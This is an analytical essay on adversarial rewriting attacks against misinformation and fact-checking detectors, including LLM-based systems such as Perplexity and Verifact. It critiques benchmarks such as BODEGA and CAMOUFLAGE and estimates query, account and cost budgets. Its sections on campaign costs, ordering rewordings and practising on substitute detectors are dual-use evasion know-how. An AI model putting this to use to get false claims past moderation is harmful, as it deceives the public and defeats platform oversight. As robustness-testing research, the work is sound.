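BODEGA sets no query limit, and its headline score leaves queries out altogether. Researchers usually score an attack on text by fixing a minimum similarity between the original and the altered version, then measuring how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Przybyła and colleagues saw no easy way to choose that minimum for something as subtle as credibility, so they turned the procedure round. In BODEGA, an altered text scores only if the verdict changes, and the score then depends on how similar the two texts are:

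BODEGA score = C × S × L

C is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 if it did not. S is similarity of meaning, which BLEURT, a trained language model, estimates on a scale from 0 to 1. L is similarity of characters, equal to 1 − d/n, where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into the other and n is the length of the longer text. BODEGA averages the product of C, S and L over all the texts, including those where the attack failed.

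An attack that ruins the text can't get a high BODEGA score, because the score multiplies its components together. One paraphrasing program changed 82% of verdicts on news articles with only about 12 queries per article, but its rewrites had so little in common with the originals (0.09 for meaning, 0.02 for characters) that its BODEGA score rounded to zero.

But the character score also penalises legitimate rewording. Suppose a thorough rewrite of the Marlow Bay hospital claim passes the detector with 0.80 for meaning and 0.40 for characters. It scores 0.32, while a one-word change with 0.70 for meaning and 0.95 for characters scores 0.665. The person spreading the claim would still prefer the thorough rewrite, because they have no reason to keep the original letters. An attack can therefore change many verdicts and still get a low BODEGA score, so readers need to see the three parts separately.

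The score didn't penalize queries, so exhaustive searches did well. On single sentences containing propaganda, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines variants of a text, came first with a score of 0.49 and an average of 887 queries per sentence. TextFooler, a simpler word-replacement program, scored 0.41 with an average of 62 queries. On Twitter threads, the genetic algorithm used about 2,600 queries each. BERT-ATTACK scored highest on news, where it changed 90% of verdicts with an average of 910 queries per article. All these figures are averages over four classifiers. An attacker limited to 100 queries per text couldn't run the genetic algorithm on propaganda and would do better with TextFooler.

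In 2024, the InCrediblAE shared task, part of the CheckThat! series of competitions on automated fact-checking, invited teams to submit attacks for evaluation in BODEGA. Some attacks needed several thousand queries for one text. A team that included Fazla entered BeamAttack, which placed near the top of the automatic ranking. BeamAttack keeps several partly altered versions of a text, tries different word changes on each, and continues with the most promising results. This avoids dead ends but takes many more queries, because the program has to submit every candidate to the classifier.

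Fazla and colleagues later extended BeamAttack, analysed its output and reported success on about 97% of texts. Their lowest success rate was 80%, for rumour threads against BERT, where the program needed roughly twice as many queries as the genetic algorithm. But human judges in the shared task found that only 7% of the team's samples kept their original meaning. Those samples all came from the fact-checking task, and nearly all targeted one classifier with extra training against attacks, so the figure may not hold for the other tasks.

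### The same attacks with 50 queries

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, published at EMNLP in November 2025, introduced TREPAT, an attack designed in response to these query counts. TREPAT has an LLM rewrite parts of a text while trying to keep the meaning. The simple version submits the rewrites as they are. The full version breaks each rewrite into separate edits and searches for a combination that changes the verdict, keeping the five variants that have lowered the classifier's score the most.

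The experiments used BODEGA's four tasks and four targets: a small recurrent network (BiLSTM), BERT, and GEMMA with two and seven billion parameters. The researchers first compared six open-weight rewriting models of one to nine billion parameters on development data. No model won on every task and the differences were mostly small, so an attacker would not need a large model. They chose a model with seven billion parameters and ran the main test on about 400 fresh texts per task, with at most 50 queries per text.

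The table compares the share of BERT classifiers' verdicts that each attack changed. The columns without a query limit come from Fazla and colleagues, and the others come from the TREPAT experiments.

| Task and average length | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | BeamAttack, no limit | BeamAttack, 50 queries | TREPAT-simple, 50 queries | TREPAT-full, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
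| Propaganda, 24 words | 70% | 35% | 98% | 24% | 56% | 39% |
| Claims with evidence, 41 words | 77% | 31% | 100% | 10% | 64% | 44% |
| Rumour threads, 320 words | 44% | 5% | 80% | 4% | 17% | 14% |
| News articles, 709 words | 96% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 30% | 19% |

The comparison is approximate because the two groups may have used different trained copies of the classifier, and BeamAttack used a narrower search in the 50-query test. The attacks were also untargeted, so the percentages include credible texts whose verdicts changed.

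BERT-ATTACK's zero on news comes from the order of its steps. Before it changes anything, it removes words one at a time and submits the text after each removal to find out which words matter most to the classifier. For an article of 709 words, that takes hundreds of queries. After 50, the program has examined about 7% of the words and has not yet submitted an attempted attack, so the zero doesn't measure how the classifier would respond to one.

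The researchers checked this by modifying BERT-ATTACK to pick words in random order and to allow changes from its first query. Against the same classifiers, the modified program changed 11% of BERT's verdicts on news and 28% of those of the smaller GEMMA.

BeamAttack is similarly limited because it normally ranks words too, and its search then widens quickly. With the settings in this test, it tries ten candidates at the first step and up to 100 at the second. Even for a 24-word sentence, ranking the words and completing the first step would take about 34 queries, leaving 16 of the 50 for a second step that may need 100. Fazla and colleagues also tested a more precise ranking method, which they had already cut from 5,000 sample texts to 500 to save queries. That version could not finish ranking the words in a text of any length within 50 queries.

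Which detector looks more robust can also depend on the attack. On news with 50 queries, the modified BERT-ATTACK changes 11% of BERT's verdicts and 28% of the smaller GEMMA's. TREPAT-simple reverses the order, changing 30% of BERT's verdicts and about 23% of GEMMA's. If a purchaser compared the two detectors with only one attack, the choice would depend on which attack the tester ran.

Running several attacks helps if the tester adds up the queries they use. If five programs each get 50 queries per text, and a text counts as evading detection when any of them succeeds, the result applies to an attacker with up to 250 queries per text. It applies to an attacker with 50 only if they know in advance which program will work on which text.

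One of the two TREPAT versions had the best BODEGA score in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and target, counting one tie. The margin partly reflects weak competition. The researchers adapted BERT-ATTACK to a small query limit but acknowledge that they found no obvious way to do the same for BeamAttack, and they expect that others could tune it and similar methods to do better. The exception was propaganda against the larger GEMMA, where TREPAT-simple changed 75% of verdicts and BERT-ATTACK only 36%. BERT-ATTACK still scored higher because its texts stayed closer to the originals, which the score also rewards. Human annotators generally thought that TREPAT kept the meaning better than the strongest rival did, though they compared only a sample of successful texts.

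### Results at 10, 100 and 250 queries

Another experiment repeated the comparison with limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries per text. Both versions of TREPAT clearly led at limits from 10 to 100. BeamAttack's advantage appeared only at 250, when it had enough queries for its wider search. Someone who tested only at 250 would therefore choose a different attack as the strongest than someone who tested at 50.

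The published curve averages BODEGA scores over all tasks and targets, so it doesn't show where BeamAttack gained. It most likely gained on short texts, because even 250 queries are too few to rank every word in an average news article. The operator of a particular detector also can't learn from the curve what share of false claims would pass within ten queries.

The average number of queries looks like a way to fill that gap, but it mixes successes with failures that ran to the limit. If s is the share of texts on which the attack succeeded, T the limit and m the reported average, and if every failure used all T queries, then the successful attacks took on average

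(m − (1 − s) × T) / s

queries. For TREPAT-simple against the BiLSTM on fact-checking, the article reports an average of 17.6 queries and a success rate of 79%. By this formula, the successes took about nine queries each. On news against BERT, the average is 38.2 and the success rate 30%, which gives about 11 queries per success. The reported averages make the attack look slow on news, when it mostly either succeeded early or failed.

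An average of nine queries doesn't show how many attacks had succeeded by the tenth query. Testers can record the query at which each text first passed the detector, then publish the cumulative share that had passed after one query, two queries and so on. Readers can then look up the share for their own query limit. They should also check that the attack suits a small limit, because a program that uses its first queries to rank words will have no early successes against any detector.

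TREPAT also relies on score feedback, which a poster would not normally get. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* says this was deliberate. A platform that runs its own classifier has the scores and can use the tool for testing, while an outsider who sees only "rejected" can't use it directly. This precaution is reasonable, but it means the experiments combine a fairly realistic number of attempts with unusually detailed feedback. The full version would presumably do worse with 50 attempts that each returned only a verdict, though how much worse is unknown. The simple version may lose less, because it doesn't assemble its texts from small scored edits.

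### Limits per text, per account and per campaign

The TREPAT article justifies its query limit of 50 by estimating that social media sites allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. It bases this estimate on help pages from Simplified and Buffer, two companies that sell tools for scheduling posts, and says that the platforms do not disclose their own maximums. However, *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) cites X's own help page for a limit of 2,400 posts a day, as of October 2023. The TREPAT estimate may still describe how much an account can post without attracting attention, but nobody has shown that it does.

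A daily posting limit also applies to an account, while the experiment limits attempts on a text. The two match only if each account works on a single text each day. Several different limits can constrain the same attacker:

| Limit | What it restricts | What sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per text | Versions of one claim | The tester, or a service that recognises rewordings of a claim | 10 queries |
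| Per account | Posts in a day, or violations before a penalty | The platform | 10 to 100 posts a day |
| Per campaign | All queries for all claims | The attacker's money, staff and deadline | 5,000 queries |

A campaign with 500 false claims and up to 10 queries for each needs at most 5,000 queries. At 100 posts a day per account, that is 50 account-days, which could mean 50 accounts for one day or one account for 50 days. At 10 posts a day, it is 500 account-days, and at X's published maximum it would be just over two.

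The total is a maximum, because a claim that passes early needs no more attempts. If half the claims passed on the fourth query and the rest never did, the campaign would use 250 × 4 + 250 × 10 = 3,500 queries. Even 500 new accounts would cost only about $50 at X's average verification price.

Ten queries per text therefore allows a large campaign, and how strict that limit is depends on the actor's goal. The limit per text matters to someone who needs one particular claim to pass by tomorrow. For an operator with 500 interchangeable claims, the total of 5,000 queries matters more, because the operator can abandon claims that are hard to get past the detector and use the remaining queries on others. A test that gives every claim the same ten attempts understates what that operator could achieve.

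It's also unclear who would enforce a limit per text. A platform can easily count an account's posts, but to stop an eleventh version of a claim, it has to recognise that all eleven posts make the same claim, even if they come from several accounts. An operator who relies on such a limit should separately test how well the platform does this.

### Attacks that learn a target first

Some attacks use queries to learn how a target behaves and then need very few for each new text. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) built one such attack, XARELLO, in *Know Thine Enemy*. They had in mind established operations such as Russia's Internet Research Agency, which could learn from experience with a platform's moderation instead of starting afresh with every post.

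XARELLO uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices according to the rewards it receives. Each action replaces one word or part of a word, and the reward is the resulting change in the classifier's score. In the learning phase, the program practises on a set of texts and estimates which replacements tend to work against that classifier. In the attack phase, it stops learning and applies the estimate to new texts.

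XARELLO looks far more efficient than BERT-ATTACK when only queries in the second phase are counted. On fact-checking against BERT, XARELLO changed 99.5% of verdicts with an average of 7.4 queries per text, while BERT-ATTACK changed 77% with 147. Przybyła and colleagues also ran XARELLO without the learning phase, to separate the benefit of learning from that of the search procedure. The untrained version changed 86% of verdicts with 74 queries per text, so learning cut the queries by a factor of ten.

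That experience came from queries to the target itself, and a fair account has to include them. For fact-checking, the program went through 3,200 training texts 20 times. Each time it made five attempts on a text, with up to five changes per attempt, so it needed between 5 and 25 queries. After each round it also tried another 400 texts to check its progress. The total is

(3,200 + 400) × 20 × 5 = 360,000 queries

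at the least, and 1.8 million at the most. The true number must lie well above the minimum, because the program started each learning run close to 25 queries per text. *Know Thine Enemy* gives the size of each part of the procedure but not this total.

If an attacker uses K queries to learn and then q more on each of N texts, it averages K/N + q queries per text. For the campaign of 500 claims, K/N is between 720 and 3,600, so a q of 7.4 adds little. The trained attacker uses about 67 fewer queries on each text than the untrained version, so it would have to attack between 5,400 and 27,000 texts to make up for the queries used in learning.

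At 100 posts per account per day, XARELLO's learning phase would take 3,600 to 18,000 account-days. One unit in the Chinese police material claimed 50,000 posts, about a seventh of the 360,000 needed at minimum. An operator might get some of this experience from posts it would have made anyway, but those posts wouldn't come with the scores that XARELLO learns from.

The training also becomes less useful when the platform changes its classifier, as the researchers acknowledge. Training didn't help everywhere, either. Against BERT on news, the trained XARELLO changed 58% of verdicts, far fewer than BERT-ATTACK did with no query limit. The researchers think the learning phase was too short to explore long articles, where few attempts succeed within five changes.

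An attacker who could run the learning phase on a private copy of the target would avoid nearly all of these queries, and 7.4 would then be the right number to compare with a platform's limit. Reports on such attacks should therefore give the learning queries and attack queries separately and state which system received the learning queries.

### Why a rejected attempt can cost more

All the calculations so far treat queries as equally expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for most security systems. A platform expects ordinary posts and charges the user nothing for them, but a post that its classifier flags as harmful may lead to a restriction or a ban. They propose this measure of an attack's cost:

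cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × penalty)

A query is flagged if the classifier labels it as bad, whatever it contains. An attack that uses few queries can still have many of them flagged. In tests on images, between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged in existing attacks that rely only on the classifier's verdict. Redesigned versions of several of these attacks approach the classifier's boundary from the harmless side, so that most of their queries would pass.

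In a test on a commercial detector of sexual images, the original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while one of the redesigned attacks needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If each query has a base cost of 1 and each flagged query adds a penalty, the redesigned attack has the lower total cost whenever the penalty exceeds about 0.92. Facebook's rules in October 2023 restricted an account for a day after seven violations. At seven flagged images per account, the original attack would have needed 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12.

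Reducing flagged queries is not always worth the extra queries it takes. Another group of redesigned attacks cut flagged queries by less than half but sent hundreds of times more queries in total, which benefits the attacker only if a flagged query costs about a thousand times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the ratio on Facebook and X could be that high or higher. They call this an educated guess, and for X they had to assume how many violations count as "repeated".

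Text attacks are probably harder to redesign than image attacks. An attacker can turn a harmless image into a harmful one in tiny steps, but can't turn an innocent sentence into the claim that Marlow Bay has lost its hospital in the same way. Most text attacks start with a claim that the detector already catches and stop as soon as a version passes, so every query before a success is rejected. An attack that succeeds on its tenth query has been rejected nine times, and one that fails after ten queries has been rejected ten times.

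Penalties would change the earlier estimate. If none of the 500 claims passed, the campaign would collect 5,000 rejections. At seven rejections per account, it would need about 715 accounts, compared with the 50 accounts for a day estimated from the posting limit alone. The verifications would still cost only around $70, but the operator would have to replace accounts continually, and platforms can look for that pattern.

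However, the penalty depends on what the platform does with a rejected post. Facebook's seven-violation rule applied to breaches of its Community Standards, but a platform may label a false claim or reduce its reach without recording a violation. The poster then loses some readers and perhaps some of the account's reputation, but keeps the account.

The penalty for a failed attempt also depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get the hospital's own correction labelled false wants the detector to reject it, so each failed attempt is a post that the detector accepts without penalty. The same number of queries can therefore incur much smaller penalties for an attacker discrediting a true claim than for one passing a false claim. BODEGA's untargeted tests average results for the two goals. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that researchers report flagged queries alongside the total,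 which would let readers decide how heavily to count each flagged query.

For a public fact-checking service, the threat model may only need to limit the total number of queries, because a verdict of "false" gives the operator no reason to penalise the customer. The commercial image detector likewise charged the same for every query, whether or not it flagged the image.

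## Test an attacker who sees only the verdict

TREPAT, BERT-ATTACK and BeamAttack all rely on scores, which someone posting on a platform doesn't see. Without scores, an attacker can't measure how close each attempt came to changing the verdict. In one common kind of attack, the verdicts on failed attempts give the attacker no information at all, so the attacker could write every attempt before sending the first.

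### Why failed attempts can teach nothing

Suppose an attacker wants the false claim that Marlow Bay closed its only hospital to get past a detector with two verdicts, "false" and "not false". The attacker sends only rewordings that still make the claim, and stops as soon as one passes. Let xₜ be the text the attacker sends at attempt t, and rₜ the reply, which is 1 for "false" and 0 for "not false". The attacker chooses each new text by some method A, using the original claim x, the earlier texts and replies, and perhaps some random choices ω:

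xₜ₊₁ = A(x, ω, x₁, r₁, …, xₜ, rₜ)

If the attack is still running after attempt t, no text has passed yet, so every reply so far is 1. The first text depends only on x and ω. The second depends on x, ω, the first text and a reply that can only be 1, so x and ω determine it too. The same reasoning applies to every later text. The attacker could therefore have written a list of ten texts in advance and sent them in order until one passed.

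An attacker who sees scores doesn't have this restriction. If the detector returned its probability to two decimals, a failed text could receive any of 50 scores, from 0.51 to 1.00. Nine failures could then produce 50⁹ different sequences of scores, about two quadrillion, whereas verdicts alone allow only one sequence. The attacker could plan a different tenth text for each sequence of scores.

Success then depends on how good the list is. If pₜ is the chance that text t passes when all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of success within T attempts is

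1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T).

A capable attacker tries the most promising texts first and varies them enough that they don't all fail for the same reason. An LLM can do both without information from the target.

The attacker learns from the verdicts when to stop and which version worked, but is no more likely to get at least one of the ten versions through than an attacker who posts all ten without feedback. Hiding its decisions therefore gives a platform only limited protection. The attacker has to post all ten versions, and the platform can penalise the account for each one it rejects.

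A tester can take advantage of this. Suppose the tester prepares n valid rewordings of a claim, submits all of them, and finds that k pass. An attacker who picked T of them at random would have at least one success with probability

1 − C(n − k, T) / C(n, T),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of 20 rewordings pass, the result is 37% for four attempts and 76% for ten. One set of replies gives the success rate at every query limit up to 20, and the tester can put the same texts to several detectors.

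### When a failed attempt is informative

The derivation assumes two verdicts, valid texts and a single claim. An attacker can learn more when any of these assumptions fails.

A third verdict, such as "not enough info", is common in practice. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) put 61,514 claims to five LLMs, and GPT-4o returned no verdict on 43% of them. An attacker who wants the hospital claim labelled "supported" still fails if the verdict changes from "refuted" to "not enough info", but learns that the rewording had some effect. An attacker who only wants to avoid "refuted" has already succeeded and will stop. That attacker's failed attempts again all return "refuted".

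The attacker can also send texts that no longer make the false claim, such as the true version about the ward, and then move the wording back towards the claim to see where the verdict changes. Either verdict is now possible for each text, so each reply affects what the attacker sends next.

An attacker can also learn across claims. If a rewording of one claim passes on the third attempt, the attacker can try something similar first on the next. XARELLO learned across texts in this way, although it used scores. An operator with 500 claims can keep reordering its list of rewordings as results come in, and a test that starts afresh with every claim doesn't measure the effect of this.

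Random variation in the detector lets an attacker succeed by sending the same text again, though it doesn't make a failed attempt informative. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, repeatedly asked seven LLMs to judge unchanged claims without any evidence. Verdicts varied between runs on about 4% of claims for GPT-4o-mini and about 94% for Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. A tester should therefore submit each original claim as many times as the attacker may submit rewordings, and compare the two success rates.

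More recent models can be very consistent and still be wrong. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave three LLMs 84 false claims that misrepresent real scientific studies, and ran each input three times. With detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict all three times for every claim, but it labelled fewer than half of the claims as incorrect. Resubmitting a text to such a detector would not help an attacker, though many false claims would pass without rewording.

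### Ten queries against four fact-checking systems

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of verdict-only feedback on fact-checking systems. It appears to be the same experiment that Bethany's team described a year earlier in *CAMOUFLAGE*. The author lists differ slightly, but both articles give the same figures, to two decimals, for the detectors' accuracy, every attack's success rate and a defence that simplifies incoming texts. The 2026 article therefore does not count as a replication of the 2025 one.

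The attack uses two instances of GPT-4o. One rewords a claim while trying to preserve its meaning, and the other revises the first one's instructions based on the results so far. To succeed, a reworded claim must change the verdict and pass automatic checks of meaning and readability. The attack stops at its first success or after ten queries.

The team ran it on 500 political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They left out statements that are impossible to verify and merged PolitiFact's six ratings into "true" and "false". The four targets were these:

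| System | How it reaches a verdict | Accuracy on the original claims |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The company's Sonar model with live web search | 86.2% |
| Verifact | GPT-4o-mini with Google Search | 82.4% |
| ICL | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct with Google Search | 71.2% |
| ClaimBuster | An older service that finds evidence by matching words | 61.0% |

The team adapted Verifact and ICL from published research systems, giving Verifact a cheaper model than its designers had used and replacing ICL's local document collection with Google Search. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, and Qwen2-VL dates from the same year. The results were public by May 2025, so every model in the experiment, including the rewriting model, was at least 17 months old by October 2026. Repeating the experiment with current models could favour either the attacker or the detectors.

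The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded within ten queries, depending on what the program used to revise its instructions.

| System | No revision | Last attempt only | All earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 14.55% | 18.14% | 19.95% |
| ICL | 20.11% | 25.00% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 35.92% | 39.56% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster | 95.02% | 93.05% | 97.02% |

Most of the successes don't require revision. With fixed instructions, the program writes up to ten rewordings of a claim and submits them one after another, much like the list in the derivation. This changed between 15% and 36% of the three modern systems' correct verdicts.

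A single ordinary rewording does much less damage. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) tested claims that come with images, using rewordings that imitate everyday LLM use. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by at most 0.026 on two Gemma 4 models. This is a net change, since verdicts that improved offset verdicts that got worse. An attacker gets ten attempts and needs only one to work. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance, at least one of the ten would work 26% of the time.

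### What revising the instructions adds

As long as the rewordings are valid, every verdict before the first success is the same, so the verdicts can't guide the revisions up to that point. This makes it doubtful that the revision step is a verdict-guided search for the detector's decision boundary, as Bethany and colleagues describe it. Without needing the target, the program can still use its earlier drafts to avoid repeating itself, and it can learn from the results of its validity checks.

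The verdicts could matter in one case, when a rewording fails the validity checks. The published procedure still submits that rewording to the detector and records any change in the verdict, which is useful information. Neither article reports how often an invalid text changed the verdict. Hiding the verdicts from the revising model and keeping everything else the same would show how much they contribute.

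Submitting invalid texts also uses up queries. A real attacker with ten attempts could check each rewording first and send only those that still make the claim. The reported rates may therefore be too low for an attacker who gets ten valid attempts.

According to the 2026 article, revision helps most against the most robust targets, but the results only loosely support this. The gain was largest on ICL, at 10.24 points, while the gain on Perplexity, the most robust system, was 5.40 points. On ClaimBuster, revising from the last attempt alone did slightly worse than not revising. The gain on Verifact amounts to about 18 extra claims out of 412. The team ran the experiment once, with an LLM whose output varies between runs, so a second run could erase a difference of that size.

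### Checking the headline figures

*CAMOUFLAGE* reports an average success rate of 46.92%, with the four systems weighted equally. Without ClaimBuster, the average is 30.2%.

ClaimBuster's result also depends on a scoring choice. It often answered reworded claims with "not enough info", which the team counted as wrong even though the service had not called a false claim true. The 97% therefore mostly reflects the failure of word matching when the words change, and it should not be included in an average for LLM-based detectors.

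The two articles also use different denominators. The 2025 article defines success over the claims that a detector judged correctly before the attack, while the 2026 article calculates its margins of error from 500 claims. The reported success rates fit the first definition. Perplexity judged 431 claims correctly, and 86 successes out of 431 is 19.95%. With a denominator of 500, every rate would be a multiple of 0.2%, and none of the four is. The smaller denominators widen the margins of error from 3.5 to 3.8 points for Perplexity, from 4.3 to 4.7 for Verifact and from 4.0 to 4.8 for ICL, but they don't change the order of the systems.

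We can use these counts to calculate accuracy under attack, which is the share of all 500 claims that a detector still judges correctly after the attacker has tried to change each correct verdict. The numbers of successes in the table are calculated from the reported rates and rounded to the nearest whole number.

| System | Correct before the attack | Successful attacks | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
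|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 431 | 86 | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| ICL | 356 | 108 | 71.2% | 49.6% |
| Verifact | 412 | 166 | 82.4% | 49.2% |
| ClaimBuster | 305 | 296 | 61.0% | 1.8% |

Under attack, ICL and Verifact get almost the same number of claims right, even though the attack success rate is 30% against ICL and 40% against Verifact. The success rate excludes claims the detector got wrong before the attack, and ICL had fewer correct verdicts to begin with. Someone choosing between them should look at both measures, and might prefer Verifact because it does better when nobody is attacking.

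Accuracy can mislead too, because about 85% of the statements in the full dataset are false. If the sample has the same proportion, a program that labelled everything "false" would be about 85% accurate, and no rewording could change its verdict. It would be more accurate under attack than all four systems but useless as a fact-checker. Both articles pool the results for true and false claims, so their success rates don't reveal this problem.

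Part of the split can be recovered from macro recall, which the articles report. It is the average of a detector's accuracy on false claims and its accuracy on true claims. For Perplexity it is 66.22%. With 425 false and 75 true claims, that implies about 403 correct verdicts on false claims and only 28 on true ones. So at most 28 of the 86 successes discredited a true claim, and at least 58 passed a false one. The success rate for passing false claims is therefore between about 14% and 21% on Perplexity. The same calculation gives 25% to 33% for ICL and 36% to 43% for Verifact. The bounds for discrediting true claims are too wide to be useful.

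Bethany and colleagues attribute the differences between systems to how they retrieve evidence, how closely they connect retrieval with judgement, and how accurate they are. Four systems are too few to separate these three causes. Also, although Verifact is more accurate than ICL, it lost a larger share of its correct verdicts, which is the opposite of what the accuracy explanation predicts.

### The comparison with word-level attacks

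Both articles compare the LLM rewriter with four older programs that change individual words or characters, including TextFooler. None of the four programs succeeded on more than 3.90% of claims against a modern system. This is weak evidence about word-level attacks, because these programs need scores and the targets returned none. The team therefore developed the attacks on a substitute, a small classifier that judges a claim from its text alone, without searching for evidence.

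The articles differ on how many times the programs could query the substitute. According to the 2025 article, they could query it without limit, and the cap of ten queries applied to the target. According to the 2026 article, all methods were allowed ten queries, and these programs had to query the substitute. If the cap applied to the substitute, it was a limit that no real attacker faces. It would also have severely weakened the programs, because the original claims average 103 characters, or roughly 17 words, which is too many to rank one at a time within ten queries.

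The 2026 article acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, but argues that the version without revision resolves this because it still succeeds far more often than the word-level programs. But that version also submits its texts directly to the target, so its results can't separate the benefit of LLM rewording from the benefit of direct access. A fair test would run a word-level attack that needs only verdicts, but the article tests none of the roughly dozen it cites.

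### What a success costs

The 2026 article puts the cost at $0.30 to $0.50 per claim, at GPT-4o's prices. Dividing by the success rate gives the cost of one changed verdict:

| System | Rewording cost per success |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | $1.50 to $2.51 |
| ICL | $0.99 to $1.65 |
| Verifact | $0.74 to $1.24 |
| ClaimBuster | $0.31 to $0.52 |

The true costs probably differ more between systems than this, because an attack on an easy target stops early and uses the LLM less. The figures exclude the target's own charges and the price of accounts.

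Rewording 500 claims for a campaign would cost $150 to $250, on top of the $50 to $70 estimated earlier for accounts on X. Both sums are trivial for the operations that OpenAI has documented. Time is not much of an obstacle either, since at 45 to 90 seconds per claim the rewording would take 6 to 13 hours one claim at a time, and less if the operator ran several at once.

### How success grows with each attempt

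Bethany and colleagues report that the full attack reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four attempts. If every claim had the same 5% chance of passing on every attempt, 40% would pass within ten attempts, which matches the result for Verifact, but only 19% would pass within four, less than half of the final figure. The real attack succeeded earlier and then slowed down, so the chance of passing was not the same for every claim on every attempt.

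The most likely reason is that claims differ in difficulty. The easy ones get past the detector in the first few attempts, so later attempts go to the harder ones. *CAMOUFLAGE* suggests that very well-known or obviously false claims are the hardest, but doesn't test this. The rewriter may also run out of new ways to rephrase a claim, which would produce a similar curve.

The curve stops at the tenth attempt, and neither article reports results beyond it. The 2025 article says the trend points to more successes with more queries. The 2026 article, apparently looking at the same curves, says going beyond ten would add less than two points.

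The article's results don't establish how much an attacker would gain from extra attempts. Suppose some claims can never pass, and each of the others has the same chance of passing on every attempt. If the success rate after four attempts is 60% of the final rate, that chance is about 15%. On Verifact, half of all claims could then pass eventually, and doubling the limit to 20 queries would add about eight percentage points to the success rate. If the rate after four attempts is 75% of the final rate, the chance is about 27%, and doubling the limit would add less than two points. Both cases fit the article's results, so a tester who needs the result for 20 or 50 attempts has to run them.

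The early successes matter to an operator who doesn't care which claims get through. With at most 5,000 queries against Verifact, the operator could make ten attempts on each of 500 claims and expect about 200 successes. If the operator gave up on each claim after four attempts, they could try 1,250 claims and expect between 300 and 380 successes.

### Word substitution without scores

Some word-level attacks need only verdicts, and researchers have begun to test them on LLMs. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents one for small query budgets. Its targets classify film reviews, restaurant and business reviews, and news topics, but none of them detects misinformation.

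The program first replaces random words with synonyms until the verdict changes, which usually leaves a badly damaged text. It then repairs the text step by step and tracks the positions where a change tends to produce the wrong verdict. Because the repairs start from a text that already gets the wrong verdict, the verdict after each one can be right or wrong, and the program can use it to check whether the repair went too far. The derivation about identical replies therefore doesn't apply to the repair phase.

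Here, "low budget" means a limit of 50 queries for film reviews, which average 20 words, rising to 400 for long reviews. The attack changed 72% of GPT-4o's verdicts on film reviews within 50 queries and 51% on Yelp reviews within 200. Guo and colleagues list the exact model as a text-to-speech version of GPT-4o mini, which is an odd choice for classifying text, so it isn't clear which model they attacked.

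The verdict-only attacks in the comparison all start with the same random replacement and have the same success rate, so these rates also don't measure what is new in the program. The attacks differ in how well they repair the text afterwards. Against GPT-4o, the new program's final version of a film review had 20% of its words changed, compared with 32% or more for the others. *PivotAttack* (2026) criticises earlier verdict-only attacks for wasting queries on this kind of search, and instead uses its queries to estimate which combinations of words most influence the verdict.

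On film reviews with 50 queries, TextFooler, which had access to BERT's scores, changed only 14% of BERT's verdicts, while the verdict-only attacks changed 91%. Scores can still be useful to an attacker, but TextFooler, like BERT-ATTACK, uses many of its early queries to rank words. Random replacement often changes the verdict quickly but damages the text.

The new program seriously damages the text. When ten volunteers read film reviews it had altered to fool BERT, they chose the original label only 70% of the time. In many of the other cases, the review may no longer have expressed the same opinion, so the classifier's new verdict may have been right. *AtomEval* (2026) finds a similar problem in fact-checking, where ordinary success rates include rewrites that changed the claim.

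A short factual claim leaves even less room for this method. Changing a fifth of a 17-word claim means changing three or four words, and many of its words are names, numbers or dates that have no synonyms. A film review repeats its opinion in several places, so the opinion can stay clear after a few words are changed. Success rates on reviews are therefore a poor guide to how well the attack works on fact-checking systems. A direct test would compare a verdict-only word attack with an LLM rewriter on the same claims, allowing ten queries each to the target and applying the same validity check.

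## Test an attacker who practises on a substitute system

An attacker who gets only ten verdicts from a target can first test possible rewordings on another detector to choose which ones to send. A query limit on the target doesn't prevent this. The substitute might be a downloaded open-weight detector, a commercial LLM combined with web search, or a small classifier trained on public data. In the strictest version of this threat model, the attacker sends the target no queries while preparing the attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses this version to study image classifiers.

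Practising on a substitute helps if the two detectors tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose again that an attacker has 20 valid rewordings of the Marlow Bay hospital claim, two of which would pass the target. If the attacker sends them in random order, the first has a 10% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one success within five attempts is 45%. Suppose the attacker instead tries all 20 on a substitute first, and five pass, including the two that would pass the target. Sending those five first raises the chance of success on the first attempt to 40% and guarantees a success within five. If the substitute's mistakes were unrelated to the target's, this order would be no better on average than a random one.

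Practising on a substitute can also change which attack looks strongest. Suya and colleagues added substitute models to a relatively weak query-based attack on image classifiers, and the improved version overturned a published claim that another attack was better. A test that allows ten queries but no practice may therefore underestimate an attacker who can also practise.

### What makes transfer likely

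An attack is more likely to transfer from one detector to another when the two share components. If they use the same LLM, they may make the same error on a sentence. If they use the same search engine, a reworded claim may lead both to the same irrelevant documents. Classifiers trained on similar data may also learn the same misleading associations.

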